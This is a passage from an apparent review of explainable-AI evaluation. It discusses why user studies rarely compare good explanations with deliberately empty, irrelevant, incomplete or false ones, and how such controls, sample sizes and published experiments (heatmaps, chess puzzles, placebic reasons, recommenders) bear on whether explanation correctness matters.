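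Nauta and colleagues quote several researchers who cared about correctness and argued for keeping people out of the evaluation altogether. People tend to prefer simple explanations that fit their expectations, so a test with users may penalise a method that accurately reports a network's strange behaviour. This is a good reason not to let users judge correctness, but it doesn't apply to an experiment in which the researcher sets how correct the explanations are and then measures how well people perform. Even so, the argument probably helped to separate research that measured correctness from research that studied users.

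The remaining reasons are inferences from how the studies were designed. Many of the researchers had built a new system and wanted to know whether adding explanations was worthwhile. They could test this directly by comparing the system with and without explanations, so they had little reason to add a group that saw deliberately worsened ones.

Some researchers also defined a good explanation as one that improved people's performance. In a 2014 study by Bansal and colleagues, one explanation was better than another if it helped people predict more of a vision system's failures. The paper on LIME similarly tested whether explanations helped people choose the better of two classifiers. This is a sensible measure of usefulness, but it leaves no separate quality that researchers could vary to test its effect on performance.

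Varying the quality of explanations was also technically difficult. To give one group explanations that are 90 per cent correct and another group ones that are 60 per cent correct, a researcher has to know the true explanations, which nobody does for a neural network. But this can't fully explain why so few studies varied quality, because several of the reviewed studies used simulated systems. The researchers who invented the soldier detector, for example, could also have invented a false explanation of its errors.

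Comparing existing explanation methods doesn't solve the problem, because the methods differ in too many ways at once. Suppose a bank tests a bar chart of influential features against a list of rules, and customers predict the loan model's decisions better with the chart. The chart may be more correct, but it may also be shorter or easier to read. The 21 film explanations had the same problem, since some were text and others were graphs or numbers.

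Cost must have mattered, and Mueller and colleagues note that research with human participants takes a lot of time and resources. An extra condition needs extra people, and a subtle difference needs many more of them. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If having an explanation at all improves scores by 0.8 standard deviations, 25 people per group are enough. If a good explanation beats a slightly worse one by only 0.4, each group needs 100, which is more than most of the reviewed studies had altogether. The large online studies could have afforded this. The one with 1,250 participants, on predicted apartment prices, used them to compare models with two or eight features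 and with visible or hidden weights.

Finally, giving people false explanations deceives them. This is a serious objection if they are patients or loan applicants making real decisions, but it seems to have deterred researchers less in laboratory studies. Shafto and colleagues misled some learners about who had picked their cards. In a 1997 study, Lerch and colleagues attributed advice to an expert system although they used no AI system. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave students made-up explanations in a 2010 study, but had no group that got true ones.

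Practical obstacles were probably not the main reason, since one study or another had overcome most of them. It seems more likely that most researchers didn't think the correctness of their explanations needed testing on people.

### Later counts

Surveys published since the review have mostly been about whether researchers test their explanations on people at all. Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of those 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a test with users.

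Suh and colleagues got a far lower figure. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, then read the papers that seemed to involve human testing.

| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On explainable AI, by keyword | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also containing terms for human testing | 253 | 1.4% |
| Still included after removal of off-topic papers | 237 | 1.3% |
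| Actually tested with people | 128 | 0.7% |

The 0.7 per cent figure is almost certainly too low. It came from a search of titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 60 participants" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent, but Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is nearly thirty times the original 0.7 per cent. Part of the difference must come from what each team counted, because a keyword search also finds papers that merely apply an existing explanation method. For papers that introduce a new method, one in five is probably the better estimate.

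Among the papers that Suh and colleagues read, nearly half of those that used the language of human testing had not tested their explanations on anyone. Eleven papers cited an earlier call for more such testing, but five of them had done none. Of the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 didn't report how many, and some relied on two or three experts.

None of these figures shows how many studies varied the quality of their explanations. Both surveys count a paper as tested with people whether it compares its explanations with no explanation or compares true explanations with false ones. The number of user studies could therefore grow a great deal without closing the gap that Mueller and colleagues described. There are already enough for Haag (2026) to combine the results of separate experiments statistically in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human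 task performance*.

Suh and colleagues did find comparisons with worse explanations. In many papers, researchers evaluated an explanation by asking people whether it was explainable, or whether it was more explainable than a baseline that was "clearly worse", for instance because it contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. People who reject such a baseline may be reacting only to the bad writing, so the new explanation could be rated more explainable even if it completely misdescribed the system.

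## What would a control with deliberately deficient explanations show?

Suppose people predict a loan model's decisions correctly 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 70 per cent of the time with them. The explanations may have taught them something true about the model, but getting an explanation may also have led them to study each case for longer or take the task more seriously, which could raise their scores even if the explanation contained nothing useful. Comparing people who get explanations with people who get none can't separate these two effects.

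Adding a third group separates the two. This group gets explanations that look like the real ones but have a known defect. If it scores 66 per cent, the gain of ten points splits like this:

$$\underbrace{70-60}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{70-66}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{66-60}_{\text{presence}}$$

If deficient explanations helped people nearly as much as good ones, most of the benefit would come from the mere presence of an explanation. Explanations can also do harm just by being there, since they take time to read and can distract people from the case.

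The calculation assumes that the presence of an explanation has the same effect whether the explanation is good or deficient. This may not be quite true, because people who notice that the explanations are uninformative may get annoyed or stop reading, and would then pay less attention than people given good explanations.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies use no explanation as their baseline. It discusses using empty or random explanations instead, to counteract people's tendency to welcome any explanation. But without a no-explanation baseline, an experiment can't measure the effect of giving people an explanation at all. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) makes the better suggestion that comparative studies include both baselines.

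### Empty, irrelevant, incomplete and false explanations

Take the refused applicant for whom missed payments counted most, debts counted less and income hardly mattered. A full explanation would give all three factors in that order. A researcher could make it worse in several ways:

| Control | What the applicant reads | What the gap from the full explanation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "You did not meet the model's standard." | The value of having any information |
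| Irrelevant | "The bank trained the model on five years of loans." | The value of information about this decision |
| Incomplete | "Your debts counted against you." | The value of what is missing |
| False | "Your income was the main reason." | The value of the truth plus the harm of the falsehood |

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) wrote placebic, or empty, explanations for a task about choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After the screen had shown that the best age for one person was 70, the placebic explanation added that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The informative version explained that the person would live long, so filing later was worthwhile because it raised the monthly payments.

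Irrelevant explanations contain information, but not about the case the reader is judging. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) produced them by swapping explanations between cases. Their system predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and readers had to judge how far off each prediction was. Some readers got the explanation for that week, some got one for a different week, and some got none. Swapping keeps the style and average length the same, and nobody has to write bad explanations.

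The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They were right 47.9 per cent of the time with the proper explanation, 45.8 per cent with a swapped one and 45.0 per cent with none, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81 respectively, so about two thirds of the rise came from having any text at all. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because an explanation was present, not because of what it said, though the effect of the swapped texts narrowly missed significance ($p = .051$). Both models also saw the feature scores that the explanations put into words, so even a perfect explanation had little to add.

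A swapped explanation may still reveal something true about how the model works in general, even though it makes false claims about the week in question. Random heatmaps are a simpler alternative. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts in which one condition highlighted words at random and another highlighted the words LIME picked.

An incomplete control tests whether a piece of information is worth including. In the email program EluciDebug, a researcher could keep the word cloud and remove the bar graph of folder sizes. If people predicted the program's decisions just as well without the graph, it would not be helping them do so, even though a completeness checklist would require it. Designers probably face the choice of what to include more often than any other, because they nearly always have to leave something out.

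False explanations are the only control that directly tests correctness. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues consider false and random explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. That is reasonable for measuring how much information an explanation provides, because a false one can also mislead. Suppose people score 62 per cent with empty explanations, 50 with false ones and 70 with true ones. True explanations beat false ones by 20 points, but 12 of those points arise because false explanations lower scores compared with empty ones.

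An experiment with only true and false explanations can't show whether a false explanation misleads people or just fails to help them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which all four groups got a heatmap and only its correctness varied, and acknowledges that the results can't show whether people did badly because a poor heatmap gave them no information or because it drew their attention to the wrong place.

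### Forks and pins

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an empty control in an experiment with chess puzzles. They recruited people online who knew the basic rules. The puzzles taught two tactics, the fork and the pin. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each puzzle had one correct two-move solution.

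Participants first practised on up to ten puzzles. When they made a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. The placebic group also got a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information to the recommendation. The third group got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" for the same puzzle. Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

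The score for each attempt was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

so a perfect solution in 30 seconds earned 0.129, and one in 48 seconds earned 0.102. Someone who needed four moves but took only 15 seconds would also get 0.129, which means that the score can't distinguish careful players from fast ones.

Ninety-seven people made 371 attempts at test puzzles. Shymanski and colleagues discarded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 attempts by 70 people.

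| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attempts before filtering | 111 | 125 | 135 |
| Test attempts after filtering | 63 | 70 | 75 |
| People remaining in the test | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Mean score in practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Mean score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The filter removed 43 or 44 per cent of the attempts in every group, so it didn't obviously favour any of them. But giving up on a puzzle is a poor result too, and the scores leave it out because they cover only puzzles that people finished within the limits.

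The gain from actionable explanations in the test splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.129-0.110}_{0.019} = \underbrace{(0.129-0.102)}_{\text{content: } 0.027} + \underbrace{(0.102-0.110)}_{\text{presence: } -0.008}$$

Only the content part was statistically significant ($p = .024$). Without the placebic group, Shymanski and colleagues could only have compared actionable explanations with none. That difference was not significant, so they might have concluded that explaining the tactics made no difference. The difference of 0.008 is too small to support their suggestion that placebic explanations may do harm by making people overconfident. If the test treated all 208 attempts as independent, the p-value of .024 is too low, because attempts by the same person tend to be alike.

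The practice scores show the opposite pattern. The placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the actionable group did slightly worse than the placebic one. Actionable explanations raised scores by 0.007 compared with no explanations, of which having any explanation at all contributed 0.011 and the content contributed −0.004. Without the placebic group, someone might have attributed the gain to the lessons about forks and pins, even though an empty sentence worked just as well.

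Whenever an explanation appeared in this experiment, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment, so people without explanations could play with fewer interruptions. Shymanski and colleagues think the blurring may have irritated the other groups. This makes every comparison with the no-explanation group harder to interpret, because any difference could come partly from the blurring. The comparison between placebic and actionable explanations doesn't have this problem, since both of those groups had the blurring.

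Participants also rated their satisfaction with the practice section and the assistant, and how much the assistant's explanations had helped them understand. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups ($p = .50$, $.85$ and $.21$), though people without explanations tended to be the most satisfied. These results don't support the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction "regardless of quality or correctness". The experiment also could not have tested correctness, because it included no false explanations.

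The experiment also tested understanding of chess rather than of an AI system. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and "This forks the king and rook" describes the position on the board, regardless of how the program chose the move. A strong player who knew nothing about the program would have done very well in the test. The experiment shows that informative sentences teach chess better than empty ones. To test understanding of the AI, the researchers would have needed a program with distinctive tendencies, such as favoring the capture of knights, and would have had to ask participants to predict its moves, including the bad ones.

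### Making the comparison fair

A deficient explanation should match the good one in length and appearance. The two chess sentences, at six and nine words, match fairly well. The heatmaps in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* match better. They had the same colours, smoothness and general look in every condition, and the researchers made them less correct only by moving the highlighted region sideways. The ungrammatical baselines that Suh and colleagues found do not meet this requirement.

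The researcher also has to check that the defect is real. Suppose that missed payments caused 60 per cent of a bank's refusals and debts caused the other 40 per cent. If a researcher swapped explanations between refused applicants at random, the chance that an applicant still got the right reason would be

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

so about half of the "deficient" explanations would be correct. Random heatmaps can also be right by luck, especially when there are few features.

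If the data are simulated or the model's design is known, a program can compare each explanation with the true one. Otherwise, independent judges can read both versions before the experiment without knowing which is deficient. The Goodness Checklist by Hoffman and colleagues should help them identify an empty explanation, but not a false one.

Another rule is to vary the accuracy of the AI separately from the quality of the explanations. If the AI is always right, people can do well by following its advice and ignoring the explanations. The experiment would also miss one of the main uses of a true explanation, which is to reveal that the AI has a bad reason, as LIME did when it showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". Crossing the two factors gives four kinds of case:

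| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Confirms good advice | Can reveal the mistake |
| False explanation | May make people doubt good advice | May hide the mistake |

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* recommends this for future studies because its own simulated AI never made a mistake. *Show me the evidence* (2026) does part of it. In its fact-checking experiment, every participant got both correct and incorrect advice, while different groups got an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. That design could easily include a group that gets false explanations.

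Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, also list model quality and explanation fidelity as separate things an experiment can vary. They reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019 and found only two that varied fidelity.

Researchers should measure performance as well as collect ratings. In the chess experiment, ratings alone would have shown no significant difference between the sentence about the fork and the sentence with no information. Ratings are still useful, because if people like a deficient explanation as much as a good one, satisfaction may be a poor way to judge explanations. The performance measure has to suit the question. Asking people to predict the system's output tests their knowledge of the system, while a score for the quality of their decisions also depends on what they know about the subject and how far they trust the advice.

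Participants who read false explanations may still believe them after the experiment. In one condition of *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants saw two explanations of the same claim, one labelling it true and the other false, so at least one had to be wrong. In an experiment like this, the researcher should tell participants afterwards which claims were true and which explanations were faulty. Warning them beforehand would be more open, but it could make them more suspicious of every explanation than ordinary users would be. Debriefing matters most in subjects like medicine or credit, where participants might act on what they have read. An empty explanation is much less of a problem because it contains nothing false.

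### How many people are needed?

The earlier rule of thumb, $16/d^2$ people per group, is for a two-tailed test. For a one-tailed test at the same 5 per cent level, with the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.645 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance.

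*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used a standard deviation of 0.173, which is what scores spread evenly between 35 and 95 per cent would have. Detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points then takes

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.487^2 \times 0.173^2}{0.086^2} \approx 50$$

people per group. Detecting 5 points takes about 148, because the required number grows with the square of the precision. An experiment with good, deficient and no explanations would need about 150 people in total for the larger difference and 444 for the smaller one.

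The required sample size also depends on the estimated standard deviation, which ranged from 0.125 to 0.237 across groups in the actual experiment. At 0.237, detecting a difference of 8.6 points would require about 94 people per group instead of 50. The chess experiment had at most 25 people per group after filtering, for which the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large.

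A one-tailed test makes sense when the only question is whether worse explanations lead to worse scores. Showing an explanation at all can raise or lower scores, as the chess scores suggest, so testing that effect calls for a two-tailed test. This increases the number of people needed per group from 50 to about 64.

A researcher may also want to show that an empty explanation has no effect large enough to matter. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a small study misses most differences. The researcher has to choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies within it. In the Social Security experiment, which had 63 people per group, Shymanski and colleagues set the margin at half a year of error in the chosen filing age. They found the average errors of the placebic group and the group without explanations were equivalent within that margin.

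### Beating a bad explanation

An explanation can do better than a deficient one and still be poor. A false control may lower people's scores below what they would have reached unaided, which would make even a mediocre explanation look good. An explanation that teaches the subject well can outperform an empty control even if it misreports how the system works. The result also applies only to the defect the researcher chose, so outperforming an empty explanation does not show that people would notice a false one, or that they need a complete one.

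The result is also ambiguous if the real explanations do no better than the deficient ones. The content may not matter, but participants may also have skipped the explanations, or the task may have been so easy that they didn't need them. A group that gets no explanations helps check the last possibility, because if that group scores close to the maximum, no explanation could have raised scores much.

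*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) shows why that group should stay in the experiment. People learned from examples to predict the outputs of image classifiers. They saw saliency maps from one of six methods, no maps, or an uninformative map made without using the classifier. The paper calls the uninformative map critical because, without it, the experiment couldn't rule out that a benefit came from people paying more attention when they have something extra to look at.

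One of the classifiers often confused kit foxes with red foxes. After the last round of training, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 54.1 per cent of the time, against 48.5 per cent for those who had seen the uninformative map and 58.8 per cent for those who had seen no map. The methods did not differ significantly on this classifier, so the order may be due to chance. But a researcher who had compared GradCAM only with the uninformative map would have reported a gain of 5.6 points.

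## What happened when people were given worse explanations?

Researchers have made explanations worse by shortening them, simplifying them, pointing them at the wrong part of the input, removing their content and making them false. Explanations that were false or pointed at the wrong part of the input have usually lowered people's performance. Their effect on people's opinions has varied much more, probably in part because some defects are easier to see than others.

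### Simpler and shorter explanations

In the 2013 music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, each of the 17 participants named five artists, and the recommender built a playlist from them. Participants listened to up to eight songs with printed explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. There were four versions of the explanations, each for four or five people:

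| Version | What explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sound, very complete | Four of the 100 real decision trees | 15 | Certainty and an overview of the system |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Certainty |
| Very sound, less complete | Four of the 100 real decision trees | 5 | None |
| Unsound, very complete | A rule about one feature of the song | 15 | Certainty and an overview of the system |

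Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of true statements the person made about the recommender minus the number of false ones. People given the most complete and accurate explanations earned three of the top four scores, including the best, 8.4. Most people given the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to work best and the most complete and accurate one to overwhelm people.

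Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People who saw the real trees but little else had some of the worst scores. Those who got the oversimplified rule with all the other information had the second-highest average. People with the two most complete explanations also named more features that the recommender used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

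The real trees were hard to read. People who had them kept returning to the tree sheets and looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the simple rule. People with the real trees also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as everyone else.

Kulesza and colleagues advise designers whose users won't read a full and true explanation to simplify it rather than leave parts out. Groups of four or five people are weak evidence for that advice. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, since participants had the sheets in front of them while answering questions about each song, and a fuller sheet contains more true statements to repeat.

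*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) varied the amount of detail in explanations of the data used to train a system. The 32 participants saw either summaries or detailed versions, with the information either all visible or hidden until they asked for it. Detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them, rated the system as more trustworthy and fair, and felt they understood it better. Hiding the details until people asked for them did not reliably reduce the effort, though it did make people feel they had learned more.

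(A project page about the same study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), reports instead that revealing details in stages kept effort about as low as with summaries, and that people preferred the summaries. The published paper is the safer guide.)

It is less clear whether the extra detail actually improved people's understanding. Anik and Bunt asked participants to criticise the system and checked whether the criticisms were accurate. In a workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), they call this a limited test because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, and warn that detail may make people overestimate how much they understand.

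### Heatmaps in the wrong place

The best evidence on correctness comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Baer, Zhang and colleagues. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict how an AI would classify wavy lines.

Each line had 200 points and wandered up and down at random. Across a stretch of 30 points, the researchers added a peak if the line belonged to class A or a valley if it belonged to class B. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap highlighted where the added peak or valley was but did not show which class it indicated. Participants had to work out that a highlighted peak meant A and a highlighted valley meant B.

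One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the added peak or valley. Everyone practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 lines, seeing the correct answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the true rule |
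|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Participants' accuracy was significantly lower when the explanations' correctness was 70 or 55 per cent than when it was 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy between 70 and 55 per cent, and they could rule out a drop of ten points or more, where ten points equals two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

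They interpret this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent correctness, below which further loss makes little difference. But a steady decline would produce much the same results. Accuracy fell by about 7 points between 100 and 85 per cent correctness and by about 8 between 85 and 70. At 70 per cent correctness, accuracy was 54 per cent and could hardly fall further, since guessing gives 50. In an easier task, where accuracy has more room to fall, a heatmap that is 55 per cent correct may therefore be worse than one that is 70 per cent correct.

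Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, and many of the rest did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. So less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well.

One possible reason is that the shifted heatmaps kept people from discovering the rule. At 70 per cent correctness, the highlighted region still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it fairly often. But during practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps scored clearly above chance on average. Researchers could test this by letting people practise with correct heatmaps and then switching them to shifted ones.

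Predicting the AI's answers and describing its rule were different abilities. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the fully correct group, 12 named the true rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. In the 85 per cent group, 17 people named the true rule, but only 8 of them reached 80 per cent accuracy. Some rules are hard to put into words, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer without showing much understanding. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and no feature of the line, so some may not have known how to use the heatmap.

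The researchers wrote the rule and generated the lines and heatmaps themselves, without using a real AI, which let them set correctness precisely. Heatmaps from real methods may be wrong in other ways, such as by scattering highlights over the whole line, and people may cope with those errors better or worse.

### Reasons without content

The term "placebic" comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of nearly everyone at a copier, and the rest also heard the real reason "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the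 experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. Popular accounts often omit that condition. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent across small and large favours combined. The standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For small favours, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is stronger evidence but comes from only 15 people per group. An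 experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports variations of the experiment. Two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. In another, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling sick, so people were evidently listening to the reasons. However, Folkes did not repeat the original wording exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which Gelman notes is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

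The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a later test by Heino and colleagues (2018), who sent teenagers text messages reminding them to wear a motion sensor. Adding a reason such as "Because your participation is precious" did not reliably change how long they wore it. The photocopier study therefore only weakly supports the idea that any explanation of an AI system will satisfy people.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten participants got no explanations, and ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got informative ones, for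 example, that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs.

| Number out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations raised trust almost as much as informative ones. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues did not test their results for significance, but the gap between two people and nine is hard to attribute to chance.

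The placebic text may not have been completely empty. When the app recommended the salad, the text said that following the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is empty, the promise of the best result may account for some of the effect, since the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result. The informative explanations didn't describe a real system, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. The experiment therefore shows that people trusted a vague account of a fictitious algorithm about as much as a more detailed one.

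Ooge, Kato and Verbert got a different result with a working recommender in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. Thirty-seven students aged 13 to 18 solved five maths exercises on a website called Wiski and received a recommendation after each one. The placebo group read that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Students given the informative explanation read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many similar students had needed.

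Informative explanations led to significantly higher trust than placebo explanations or no explanation when the researchers combined answers to questions about competence, honesty, transparency and similar qualities. Answers to a single question about trust did not differ significantly. The placebo did not differ significantly from no explanation on any measure, and the placebo group gave the lowest median ratings for the website's competence and integrity.

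The two studies are too small to settle whether empty explanations raise trust. Ooge and colleagues had only 12 or 13 students in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their students also saw the same empty sentence after every exercise, which gave them more chances to notice that it explained nothing. Unlike the text in the nutrition app, the sentence did not promise a better result.

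Empty explanations have done little for performance. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who got them did worse in the test than people who got informative ones. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues measured how many years each chosen filing age was from the best one:

| Average error in years | Practice | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
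| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

The group with informative explanations made the smallest errors in the test, while the placebic group did slightly worse than the group without explanations. But most of the informative group's lead over the group without explanations was already there in practice, when it was 0.28 years, compared with 0.35 years in the test. The explanations may have begun to help during practice, or the informative group may have been a little better from the start.

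### Meaningless and false explanations

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs. The labels were right 95 per cent of the time for some students and 70 per cent for others. Some students saw boxes around the parts of the picture that supposedly decided each label. Meaningful boxes surrounded features such as eyes, ears and snouts, while meaningless ones mostly surrounded background or plain patches of fur.

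The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups, even though all the groups had seen the classifier perform equally well. Meaningful boxes made no significant difference compared with no boxes, so neither kind of explanation significantly raised students' expectations.

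The low expectations may have been reasonable, although Nourani and colleagues treat them as an underestimate. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the grass behind them. It could get 95 per cent of one set of pictures right because most of the dogs are outdoors, then fail on dogs photographed on a sofa. Someone who believes an explanation that highlights the grass should expect more mistakes on new pictures. LIME's list of header words was meant to prompt the same inference about the newsgroup classifier.

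Nourani and colleagues also stress that a meaningless explanation is not necessarily false. If a classifier used the grass to identify a dog, a box around the grass would be correct and one around the dog's face would be false. Their experiment shows how people react to explanations that clash with their own ideas about cats and dogs. It can't show the effect of correctness, because there was no real classifier for the boxes to describe.

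A later experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested how the accuracy of explanations affected people using a system that recognises activities in videos. People performed worse and agreed with the system less often when they were given low-accuracy explanations than when they were given accurate ones or none at all.

False explanations can do harm even when the AI's advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that few studies had considered this. They asked 136 people to identify bird species with help from an AI that explained its advice in ordinary language, according to a summary by Morrison and Spitzer. Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts.

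Baer and colleagues also describe two similar experiments. In one, Spitzer and colleagues used written explanations in a task about architectural styles. Incorrect explanations made people's decisions with the AI less accurate, and people also did worse when they later had to identify styles on their own. In the other, Cabitza and colleagues found similar harm when they gave people inconsistent explanations of logic puzzles.

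The lasting effect in the architecture experiment is the most worrying of these results. If an AI correctly calls a church Gothic but gives its round arches as the reason, the reader gets the right answer for this church but learns a false rule that will produce wrong answers for others. A test that only checked whether people accepted good advice would miss this harm.

However, "incorrect" meant something different in these experiments than it does in discussions of faithfulness. According to Baer and colleagues, the false explanations of birds did not match what participants could see. They were wrong about the bird, whatever the AI had based its advice on, so an explanation that accurately reported an AI's mistaken belief about birds could still count as incorrect. The experiments also measured how well people made decisions with the AI's help, so poor results could come from lost trust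 in good advice as well as from misunderstanding.

### Why trust and performance can move apart

Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations lowered it. Much of this disagreement makes sense if trust depends on whether people can see the defects. Anyone can tell when a box has missed the dog in a picture, but the empty sentences in the nutrition app gave readers nothing to disagree with.

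Some people in the music experiment noticed that the single-feature rule was too simple. One of them, who kept seeing loudness given as the reason, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". The three lowest trust scores all came from the group that received this rule. People in this group were right that their explanations were inaccurate, but they also rated them as incomplete, although the explanations covered as much of the system as any other group's. Once people had found one fault, they seem to have marked the explanations down for everything.

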